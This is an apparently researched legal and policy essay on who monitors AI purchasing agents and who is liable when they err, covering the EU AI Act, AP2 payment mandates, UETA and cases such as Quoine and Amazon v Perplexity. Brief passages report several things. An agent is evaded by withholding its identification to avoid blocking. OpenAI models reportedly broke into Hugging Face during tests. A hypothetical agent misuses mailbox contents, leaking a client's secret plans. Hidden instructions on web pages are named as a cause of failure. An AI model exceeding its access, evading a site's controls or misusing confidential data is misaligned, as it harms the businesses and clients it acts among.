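The EU will make monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 with systems such as recruitment software. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system. Under *Article 72*, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider needs a written plan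 for this monitoring, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template.

The deployer also has duties under *Article 26*. A company that uses a recruitment agent must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a privacy professionals' association, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. A deployer should be able to say who the reviewer is, what would make that person intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

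A provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the EU AI Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to *Article 20*. It must also report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, according to the text of Article 73 on ai-act-law.eu. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* reports that the Commission's draft guidance would transfer the provider's reporting duties to the deployer if the provider doesn't answer the deployer within 24 hours.

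These rules divide the work sensibly, but the Act doesn't set error thresholds or require anyone to monitor the agent in real time. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough, since a rejected applicant might not suspect the agent until the following year.

### Who should watch

IMDA addresses its framework to organisations that deploy agents, including those that buy them from others, so much of its advice on anomaly detection and change reviews falls on the deployer. GovTech can follow this advice, but an architecture practice with thirty employees can't. IMDA suggests that deployers ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and access, and choose another product or a narrower task if they don't get them. The practice could ask, but it has little influence over a supplier that charges it $40 a month.

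The software company is much better placed than the practice to notice when the agent's behaviour changes, because it sees 2,500 orders a week and the practice sees about five. It also knows when it changed the instructions or the model. PwC Singapore divides the work this way inside the firm for an agent system that drafts reports. The team that built the system monitors it for model changes and manages updates, and the staff who use it review the drafts.

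A provider's continuing control also gives the law a reason to expect it to act. Observer describes a case in which the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app. In 2025 a US judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, reasoning that the defendants had created the risk by releasing the app, could foresee the harm and had the power to reduce it. The case settled in January 2026, so it set no precedent, but the reasoning would apply readily to a company that can update or switch off its agent on any given day.

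The provider can't judge whether a purchase makes sense for a particular customer. An order for $400 of foam board might be a mistake at a law firm but routine for architects who build models. The customer knows its own projects and budget, so it has to look for purchases nobody needed and for permissions it no longer wants the agent to have.

If the office manager checked every order herself, at three minutes each, 20 orders would take her an hour a month, which may well cost the practice more than the $40 subscription. At the declared error rate, she would find a wrong item only about once every three or four months, and it is hard to stay attentive for that long.

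IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, because a low rate may mean they approve without reading. But if the agent is fairly accurate, careful reviewers would also have a low rate. A company could learn more by occasionally showing reviewers a deliberately wrong proposal, which the software would never carry out, and seeing whether they reject it.

| Party | What it can see | What it should watch for |
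|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Orders from all customers, and every change to the agent | Rising error rates, manipulation, the effects of updates |
| Deployer | The purpose of the work, the budget, its own staff and accounts | Unneeded purchases, permissions that are too wide, tasks outside the declared job |
| User | Her own request and what arrives | Orders the software refers to her, wrong deliveries |

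Under this division, a provider couldn't satisfy its duty by contractually requiring the user to monitor everything the agent does. It would have to send her a manageable number of well-chosen questions, and it would still be responsible for the signals only it can see.

### Privacy and cost

To monitor an agent, the provider has to see what its customers do. The purchasing agent's traces show what the practice buys and from whom, and they may include private messages if the agent can read the mailbox. Records that nobody can delete may also conflict with data protection law, which often gives people a right to have their data erased.

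The company can reduce the problem by separating the kinds of data. Order numbers, product codes, prices and software versions reveal fairly little, and they are enough for the weekly count and the $500 rule. Sellers' pages are mostly public, so the company can keep copies to check for hidden text. It could store emails separately, delete them after a few weeks unless an alert concerns them, and let its staff open them only with the customer's permission. An unreported fault might be impossible to trace once the emails are deleted, but this seems better than keeping everybody's correspondence.

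Measuring how attentively people review an agent's work also means monitoring those people. IMDA proposes recording response times and using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ widely from the norm. An employer that does this should tell its staff and use the results to improve the review process before using them to judge individuals.

Close monitoring by other AI models can be expensive. In August 2026, thezvi quotes Sam Altman as saying, OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems and alignment research. Altman gave no figures, but monitoring a purchasing agent takes far less compute. If a second model could review an order for 10 cents, checking all 20 of the practice's monthly orders would cost $2, or 5 percent of the $40 subscription. The company could cut this further by reviewing only orders above $200 and orders from sellers the practice hasn't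 used before. If it still couldn't afford the checks, it should raise the price or limit the agent to purchases the practice can return.

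## What a provider owes to counterparties and strangers

The stationer that sells toner to the architecture practice has no agreement with the software company. When an order arrives, the stationer packs the goods and pays a courier. If the practice then refuses the delivery because its agent misread a request, the stationer loses money because of software it did not choose and can't inspect.

An agent can also harm people it never deals with. Suppose the purchasing agent gets stuck in a loop and sends the stationer's website 40,000 requests in an hour, and the site goes down for the rest of the day. A florist's website on the same server goes down too. The stationer at least knew that customers might order through software, but the florist had no warning.

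### The missing contract

Privity prevents both businesses from suing on the promises the software company made to the practice. But since 1999, English law has let an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract expressly says so or if the term is meant to benefit them. Suppliers commonly remove this right with one sentence in their standard terms.

If the agent's order bound the practice, the stationer still has a contract with it and can claim the price. The florist has no contract with anyone in the chain.

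The missing contract can also hurt the provider. The $480 cap on the software company's liability binds only the practice, which accepted it. If a court found that the company owed the florist a duty of care, she could claim her full loss. The company might have an indemnity from the practice, like the one in Meta's terms, but a thirty-person firm may not be able to pay a large claim.

A rule of agency law might help the stationer. Someone who makes a contract on another's behalf impliedly promises that he has authority to do so. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent granted a lease that his principal had not authorised, and an English court made the agent's estate compensate the tenant even though the agent had acted honestly. Software can't make such a promise, so the stationer would have to argue that the software company made it by operating the agent. That argument seems plausible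 if the company runs the agent on its own servers and submits orders in its customers' names, but it is much weaker if the practice runs the software itself.

### How close the relationship must be

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. In new kinds of case, English courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough (called proximity), and whether a duty would be fair. Proximity is usually easy to show when carelessness injures someone or damages their property, and hard to show when it only costs them money.

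*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) illustrates the difference. Contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled inside and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on further batches it would have melted during the power cut. By the same reasoning, the florist probably couldn't claim for the orders she missed while her site was down. She would have a better claim if the crash had destroyed her customer records, though courts have not settled whether lost data counts as damaged property.

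The stationer's loss is also purely financial, so the stationer would need to show that the software company had taken some responsibility towards it. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor bought shares in a company after reading its audited accounts and alleged that the auditors had been careless. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty, because the audit was meant to help existing shareholders supervise the company, not to help people decide what to buy. A seller that relied on the purchasing agent's product page would have a similar problem, since the page is written for customers. A statement meant for sellers, such as an agent card, creates a closer relationship between the software company and the seller.

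The usual reason for this limit is that one mistake can cost thousands of people small sums, and nobody could estimate or insure the total. That concern is fair for the florist's missed orders but applies much less to the stationer, because the agent chose this seller and the loss can't greatly exceed the value of the order. Courts could therefore recognise a duty to sellers without exposing providers to unlimited claims. Without such a duty, a provider would be safest telling sellers nothing, although they need information to protect themselves.

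### What a counterparty needs to know

A seller needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, who the agent acts for, and what the principal has authorised. If the seller knows that no person has looked at the order, it can ask for confirmation before cutting a carpet to size. It needs the principal's name to know whom to bill, and the limits of the agent's authority to decide which orders to accept.

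Telling counterparties what an agent is authorised to do also protects the principal. If the practice connects the agent to its account with the stationer, the stationer can reasonably believe that the practice has authorised the agent's orders, and apparent authority may bind the practice to a $1,900 purchase. If the stationer has seen that the agent has a $500 limit, it can't reasonably believe that the practice authorised that purchase.

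Some providers don't give sellers even the most basic of these facts. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, which can shop for its users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon compared Muse to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

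Amazon's demand to know about the agent is easier to justify than its demand to exclude it. Perplexity, another AI company whose shopping agent Amazon has tried to block, argues that Amazon mainly wants people to see its advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's remark that AI agents "don’t have eyeballs". Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy For Me", which orders goods from other merchants for Amazon's customers (Future of Privacy Forum, *From Chatbot to Checkout*).

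Providers can reasonably object that shops can block agents they recognise. If only honest providers identify their agents, they lose access while less honest competitors keep it. This is a good reason to require every provider to identify its agents, and to decide separately when a shop may refuse an agent.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol carries authority

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that gives sellers and payment companies evidence of what a user authorised. It relies on mandates, records that the user approves and signs cryptographically. It also requires a "trusted surface", a screen that obtains the user's informed consent. An agent's provider may supply this screen, but the language model must not collect the approval itself.

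If the office manager is available when the agent buys a cartridge, the purchase typically goes as follows:

1. She asks for toner, and the agent assembles a cart with the stationer.
2. The stationer signs the cart to show that it will supply those goods.
3. The agent asks a credential provider, a company that holds the practice's payment details, for a suitable payment method.
4. The trusted surface displays the final cart and payment method, and she approves them after proving her identity.
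5. Her approval creates a signed Checkout Mandate that lists the goods. The stationer receives it and can use it as evidence in a dispute.
6. A separate Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider and the stationer. The card network and the bank that issued the card may receive it too, along with a signal that an agent took part.
7. The bank approves or declines the payment. Before that, any of the companies involved can demand a further check, which she completes on a trusted screen such as her banking app.

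If a user wants the agent to buy while she is away, the agent must first repeat back its understanding of her request. She confirms it and proves her identity, for instance with a fingerprint. The Checkout Mandate then contains conditions instead of a finished cart, such as "black toner for the upstairs printer, under $80". AP2 calls this mandate "open". It becomes "closed" when the agent determines that it can meet the conditions, and the purchase proceeds. A stationer that isn't sure which cartridge would satisfy her can insist that she return and confirm.

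The protocol also keeps the agent from handling the full card details and shows each company only the information it needs for its part of the transaction.

### What card networks check

A signed mandate is more useful if the seller can also tell which agent sent the order. Mastercard, Visa and American Express each run a programme that certifies shopping agents. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for sellers, the networks check four things before they list an agent:

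- It confirms the customer's identity and gets explicit authorisation before it buys.
- It pays with tokens, which are substitutes for card numbers, and never stores the numbers themselves. A network can limit a token to one seller, an amount or a period.
- It records and passes on exactly what the customer asked for, including quantities and constraints.
- It follows privacy law and the network's rules on data.

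Once an agent passes, the network adds it to a registry that sellers can consult. The agent's operator registers a public key there and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request to a seller's website with the private key, and the seller, or the company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature against the registered key. Each signature includes an expiry time and a number that works only once, so a thief can't copy an old request and resend it.

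The guide tells sellers to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes, but both of its example signatures are valid for an hour. One of its sample programs accepts the labels that Visa's agents use but rejects Mastercard's own, so a seller that copied it would turn away some of the agents it meant to admit.

An agent missing from the registry isn't necessarily dishonest. Some people shop with open-source agents they run themselves, and Mastercard advises sellers to treat these orders like any other online card payment. The ordinary rules on disputed payments apply to listed agents too, so a stationer that has checked the signature, the token and the registry could still ship the toner and have the payment reversed. American Express does offer cardholders some cover for registered agents' errors.

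### What a valid mandate leaves unproved

None of the four checks measures how well the agent chooses. The agent could pass on the words "black toner for the upstairs printer" exactly and still buy a cartridge that doesn't fit. The law firm FBT Gibbons calls purchases like this "misauthorized": the customer delegated something, and the agent and the payment were genuine, but she didn't get what she meant to authorise. The firm lists five kinds of evidence that will decide these disputes, and mandates supply only part of that evidence.

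| Evidence needed | What AP2 can supply | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The cart or conditions she signed | The conversation that led to them |
| The agent's permissions when it acted | The conditions in an open mandate | The provider's own settings that day |
| How the agent decided | Nothing | Why it picked this cartridge, which only the provider's trace may show |
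| The seller's terms | The cart the seller signed | Terms that appear elsewhere on the seller's website |
| The payment authorisation | The Payment Mandate and receipt | Little |

A seller with a valid mandate has a strong case for keeping the payment if the office manager approved the exact cart. The seller can't know which printers the practice owns, and the manager had a chance to check the order. Any remaining dispute should be between the practice and the software company, which may have recommended the wrong item.

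An open mandate is harder to judge because the agent decides that the purchase meets the conditions. The stationer can check a price limit or a quantity, and should bear the loss if it ships ten cartridges when the mandate allows one. If the condition refers only to "the upstairs printer", the stationer can't check it, so the provider is the better party to answer for the agent's choice. A provider could prevent many of these disputes by turning vague requests into conditions a seller can verify, such as a printer's model number.

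AP2 aims to give payment networks evidence on which to base their own liability rules, but it does not itself decide who pays. Banks also have to fit these cases into consumer rules that predate AI agents. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a consumer's protection depends partly on whether whoever made the transfer had actual authority. FBT Gibbons notes that a consumer might say she never authorised a particular purchase, and her bank might reply that she gave the agent valid credentials.

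### When US law binds the principal

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, applies in 49 US states. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without human review. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks AI shopping agents could fit this definition, which doesn't depend on any particular technology.

Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. So the stationer can't lose its contract with the practice merely because one program placed the order and another accepted it. The order must still be attributable to the practice, so a stranger who took over the agent would not automatically bind the practice.

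Section 10(2) lets an individual undo an order if she made an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent and the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must promptly tell the other party, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The right to reject purchases in the Loyal Agents template is based on this rule. The table applies the rule to an example from Stern and Greenwood, an order for 100 self-heating mugs instead of one.

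| What happened | Can the buyer undo the order under section 10(2)? |
|---|---|
| A shopper types 100 into a shop's automated checkout, which has no review step | Yes, if she acts promptly and returns the unused mugs |
| The same, but the checkout displays the order and lets her change it | No |
| She asks her own assistant for one mug, and it orders 100 without showing her | Disputed |
| The architecture practice's purchasing agent makes the same mistake | No, because the practice is not an individual |

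Stern and Greenwood and the Future of Privacy Forum both think the right to undo covers a mistake by the shopper's own assistant, so they advise providers to let users review purchases. Stern and Greenwood add that no contract term can remove the right. Like the template's, their reading of the section is generous, because in the mug example the shopper's own assistant made the error. The shopper could argue that the assistant really belongs to its provider, but her order is with the shop, which had nothing to do with the missing review step.

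If courts accept the broader reading, sellers will bear the cost of badly designed assistants. A seller could try to protect itself with a review page, since Stern and Greenwood say that a shopper who could have corrected an error and didn't has arguably accepted the purchase. But an agent might click through the page without showing it to the shopper, and it is unclear whether she would then have had an opportunity to correct the order. AP2's trusted surface avoids this problem when the shopper is present, because she has to approve the cart herself.

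Outside section 10(2), the ordinary law of mistake applies. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an assistant books a trip to Paris, France for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. American courts rarely release a buyer from a contract because of a mistake on her own side, but they may do so if the seller had reason to know of it. The customer would have a better case if the assistant had left the French hotel a note about the conference in Texas. A stationer that receives an ordinary order for one cartridge has no reason to suspect a mistake.

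UETA settles whether the buyer and seller have a contract, and leaves the provider's liability to other law.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

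Moffatt claimed only against the airline, not whoever had built the chatbot, and his direct commercial relationship with the airline made the duty easy to establish. The stationer has no comparable relationship with the software company. If the practice's agent gave the stationer false information, such as a promise to pay within a week, *Moffatt* would support a claim against the practice but would be weak support for one against the provider. The tribunal also handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

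### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity, the provider of Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

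Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 federal judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

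On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated that injunction. It reasoned that the statute applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It relied heavily on evidence that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. It also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court refused Amazon's further attempt to stop the assistant.

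The appeals court gave providers a possible defence to hacking claims when the user's own browser makes the connection. It expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort, which covers negligence. A stationer whose site crashed under 40,000 requests could still sue the software company for negligence. The ruling would also help a provider much less if its agent ran on the provider's own servers and no user had asked for the access, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests. Even then, a claimant would have to prove that the access was intentional, as the hacking statute requires.

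Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the decision in McCarthy's article, points to an older case that went the other way. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Goldman recalls that RMG also passed its customers' requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. He expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users, and to treat the provider as the responsible party once that help passes a point that nobody has yet defined.

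This case may help define that line. Constantin reports that Amazon's amended complaint, filed on 21 September, accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, though Amazon has yet to prove them.

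Under the appeals court's reasoning, a shopper could lose her account because of a dispute between two companies. If the user is the one accessing the store, she is also the one who may be breaking its rules, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon relies on those terms in the message it shows to people who use Muse, which says that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

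A provider that knows a shop has refused its agent should tell its customers before they send the agent there. For example, if a stationer bans automated orders, the provider should remove it from the list of sellers that an office manager can approve, or at least warn her that her office's account is at risk.

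## How the duties are tested when an outcome is unexpected

A surprising result doesn't by itself show that the software company broke a duty to the architecture practice. The purchasing agent may have gone beyond the capabilities the company declared, malfunctioned on an ordinary order, made a sensible choice that turned out badly, or caused a kind of harm nobody had considered. The practice loses money in every case, but its claim against the company is much stronger in some than in others.

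### Four kinds of unexpected outcome

| Kind | Example | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the declared limits | Every approved seller is out of toner, so the agent buys some from a shop that isn't on the list, and the shop never delivers | Whether the company should have enforced the limit |
| Malfunction inside the limits | The agent orders a $60 cartridge twice after a page times out | Whether the company should have prevented the fault |
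| Defensible judgment that turned out badly | The agent buys $420 of paper from the cheapest approved seller, which goes bankrupt before delivery | Whether a competent buyer would have made the same choice |
| Harm nobody had in mind | The agent tells a seller about a client's secret building plans to get a discount, and the news raises the price of the client's site | Whether anyone should have foreseen this sort of loss |

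The purchase from the unlisted shop is the easiest case for the practice, because the company had declared that its agent buys only from approved sellers, and a simple program could have checked the shop's name against the list.

A customer who reads that an agent can order supplies reasonably expects it to order them once, so the company can't defend the double order by pointing out that each order was under $500.

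The bankruptcy is different because the agent did its job. A human buyer with the same information would probably have chosen the same seller, so the practice would have no claim unless the company had guaranteed delivery. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that writing instructions for every possible situation is impractical. A principal who delegates a task therefore leaves some choices to the agent, and reasonable choices sometimes turn out badly.

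The test is what the agent knew or could easily have found out when it ordered. If the trade press had reported the seller's difficulties a week earlier, the practice could argue that a careful buyer would have gone elsewhere, but it couldn't argue that from the bankruptcy alone.

In the case of the building plans, the practice had let the agent read its mailbox so that it could follow up deliveries. The agent used information from the mailbox to argue for a bulk discount, the seller's employee repeated that information, and the landowner raised the price by $200,000. Someone designing a stationery agent would think of wrong goods and wasted money long before land prices.

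The two sides will often disagree about which kind of case they have. If the agent buys a cartridge that doesn't fit, the company may say the agent reasonably interpreted an ambiguous request, while the practice may say it malfunctioned. They need to establish the facts before either description is useful.

### The order of questions

An investigator can save time by asking these questions in order:

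1. What did the agent do, according to the trace?
2. What had the principal authorised?
3. What had the provider declared?
4. Which step failed?
5. Should monitoring have caught the failure?
6. Did the failure cause the loss?

The trace comes first because it may end the dispute, for instance by showing that an employee placed the order by hand or that the seller sent the wrong goods. Authority comes before the declaration because the office manager may have asked for something the company never offered, in which case she took on some of the risk.

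Suppose she asks for "paper for the big printer", and the agent orders coated rolls for $430. The printer needs uncoated paper, so the ink smears. The practice can't print its drawings and misses the deadline for a design competition. It claims the $430 and the $6,000 it had spent on its entry.

The trace shows that the agent opened the practice's list of printers, which specified uncoated paper, and ordered coated rolls a minute later. The office manager had authorised a purchase of paper for that printer, and the $430 order was within the company's declared limits. The order went through correctly, so the failure was in the agent's reasoning, which didn't use the paper specification it had already retrieved.

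The answer to the fifth question depends on whether the company's other customers had the same problem. If forty of them had returned the wrong paper that month, the company should have noticed and stopped the agent from buying it. If this was the first such mistake, monitoring could hardly have prevented it.

To prove causation, the practice has to show that it would have met the deadline with the right paper. If the printer had broken down that morning anyway, the practice could recover at most the $430. If the rolls had sat unopened for a week in which she could have exchanged them, the company would argue that the practice had contributed to its own loss.

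To find out which step failed, an investigator can look for the three kinds of cause in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025): system factors, such as the model's training data; contextual factors, such as hidden instructions on a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. Buying the coated paper looks like a cognitive failure. If the seller's page had described the rolls as uncoated, the main cause would have been contextual, and the practice might have had a better claim against the seller.

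The paper also lists evidence that helps separate these causes: activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. It recommends that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request. A $430 order will usually have no investigator, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. The company should therefore give the practice the trace of any disputed order, especially if it wants to argue that the agent's choice was reasonable.

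### What one wrong order proves

Suppose the company declares that its agent gets 99 percent of orders right. Its customers place about 10,000 orders a month, so the company should expect about 100 wrong orders a month even if the declaration is true. The coated paper order could easily be one of them.

The practice would learn more from a new test of 100 typical orders on a copy of the sellers' websites. The table gives the chance of each result if the agent's true success rate is 99 percent and the orders are independent.

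| Wrong orders out of 100 | Chance at a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |
| Five or more | 0.3% |
| Thirty or more | Practically zero |

Two wrong orders would therefore be weak evidence against the company, because an agent as reliable as declared would do that badly in about one test in four. Five would be strong evidence that the declared rate is too high, and thirty would refute it. The practice should leave the coated-paper order out of the total, because it picked that order for having gone wrong.

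A perfect score wouldn't prove the declaration either, because an agent with a true success rate of only 97 percent would get all 100 orders right about one time in twenty.

An expert could also run the disputed request 100 times. Thirty failures would show that the agent is bad at this request, but the company's average might still be accurate. If requests like it make up 2 percent of all orders and fail 30 percent of the time, they add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. The practice could better argue that the company should have found this weakness in testing and told customers to approve such orders themselves.

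The declared rate also doesn't excuse a mistake that the company carelessly failed to prevent, such as the double order.

### When reruns mislead

A rerun is useful only if it repeats the conditions of the original order, and several of these may have changed by the time of a dispute. The model developer may have updated or retired the model, the seller may have rewritten its page, and the agent's memory may now contain later orders.

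Rewording a request can change the result, and Gabison and Xian report that irrelevant details in the surrounding text can too. An expert who types "paper for the large printer" instead of "paper for the big printer" is therefore testing a slightly different order.

With a complete trace, an expert could avoid much of this problem by replaying the order against the stored pages. But if the developer no longer offers the old model, the company can only test a newer one, which might succeed every time because the developer has fixed the fault, or fail because of a new one. In that case, other customers' orders from the same week are probably better evidence, since the same version of the agent handled them.

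If the company could have kept the old conditions but didn't, it shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty. This doesn't apply to changes outside its control, such as the developer withdrawing a model, though the company could still have kept its earlier test results.

Even a perfect replay shows only how often the agent makes a mistake under those conditions. If it buys coated paper in 30 runs out of 100, nobody can be sure that the original order went wrong for the same reason as those 30.

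### What written reasoning can show

The agent may have written an explanation before it ordered, such as "coated rolls are the best value for large drawings". That doesn't establish why it chose them, because a model's written reasoning may not match what led to its choice. Researchers are developing methods to examine a model's internal workings, but a dispute over paper would hardly justify the cost of hiring experts to use them.

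A company can often check an explanation by experiment. If the agent wrote that it chose the coated rolls because they were cheap, an expert can replay the order with the coated rolls at twice the price. If the agent still buys them most of the time, price probably wasn't the reason, but if it switches to uncoated paper, the explanation becomes more believable.

The agent's explanation can also prove what information the model had. If the agent wrote that the printer needed uncoated paper, the model clearly had that fact, whether or not it affected the choice. The company then couldn't blame the practice for failing to provide it.

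### Whose state of mind counts when programs trade

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew or intended. For example, a buyer who knew that a seller had offered goods at an absurd price by mistake may not be able to hold the seller to the contract. When a program does the buying, a court has to decide whose knowledge to consider.

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market active, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so the program could no longer fetch prices and orders on the exchange gradually thinned out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought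 ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from the trading firm B2C2, whose program was designed to offer ether at 10 bitcoins each when there were too few orders on the exchange to calculate a normal price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

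Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had bought by mistake. Four of the five judges disagreed, holding that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. They also considered what would follow if the mistake did count. Both programs were deterministic (they always gave the same output for the same input), and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The court therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made.

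On this approach, Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and that he meant to profit from that mistake. The trial judge found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority gave the email little weight because the contracts had already been made.

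Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this email showed the right answer. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded that the trades could only have resulted from a serious error. If so, the court could cancel them, provided this didn't harm others who had since acquired the bitcoins. In his view, the majority's test required Boonen to predict the future. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, so it would be artificial to imagine a person looking at each trade.

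The majority's test is difficult to apply to an AI agent. Suppose the stationer's page lists a $60 cartridge at 60 cents by mistake, and the purchasing agent buys 800 of them for $480. The software company's programmers wrote no rule about absurd prices, so a court that asked what they knew would find no knowledge of the mistake, and the practice could keep the cartridges. Under Mance's test, the stationer could get out of the sale because any reasonable buyer would have recognised the mistake.

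Mance's test seems better suited to agents. If a company is responsible only for what its programmers had in mind, then the more decisions it leaves to the agent, the more of its accidental windfalls it can keep. But IMDA notes that under Mance's test the parties couldn't be sure a contract would stand until a court had decided what was commercially reasonable. A cartridge priced at 60 cents is an easy case, but one priced at $25 could be a mistake or a clearance sale.

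*Quoine* also leaves open whether a court should treat what an agent writes in its trace as the knowledge of the practice using it. The purchasing agent might write "this price is probably an error" and then place the order, though no person at the practice or the company knew of the error. From a human buyer, that sentence would be strong evidence of knowledge. The majority's reasoning about deterministic programs gives a court little help here.

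### A model law on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts trade laws for countries to adopt, addressed part of this problem in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under article 7, if someone uses an automated system to do something, such as order goods, the law treats what the system does as that person's own act, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result doesn't change this. The practice therefore couldn't deny that an order was its own merely because the agent had done something unexpected.

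Under an exception in Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the practice has bought one cartridge a month for years and its agent orders 300, the stationer should probably ask before shipping them. If the agent orders one cartridge of the wrong type, the stationer has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the sale stands.

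The drafters considered a general rule for inferring a party's state of mind from how a system was designed and put into use, but decided to leave the question to judges. The model law also doesn't cover a user's claim against the company that supplies the system, so it would help decide whether the practice must pay the stationer, but not whether the practice can recover the money from the software company.

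### Foreseeing a risk, a type of harm and the way it happens

In negligence, a company isn't responsible for every consequence of its carelessness. IMDA separates three things it might have foreseen:

- **A risk of harm.** If nobody could have foreseen that carelessness might harm someone in the claimant's position, the company owed that person no duty of care.
- **The type of harm.** The company pays only for types of loss that were reasonably foreseeable. Lawyers call other losses too remote.
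- **The manner of harm.** The company generally doesn't need to have foreseen how the harm would come about.

The British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows that the manner of harm matters little when the kind of harm was foreseeable. Workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy knocked a lamp into it. The vapour exploded and burned him severely. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

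This rule covers many surprises from AI agents. In one of the group's examples, a company that runs a trading agent might never imagine the agent stealing from other users' accounts, but would certainly foresee that it could cause financial loss. Similarly, the software company could hardly escape a claim for the double order by saying it hadn't expected that particular page to time out.

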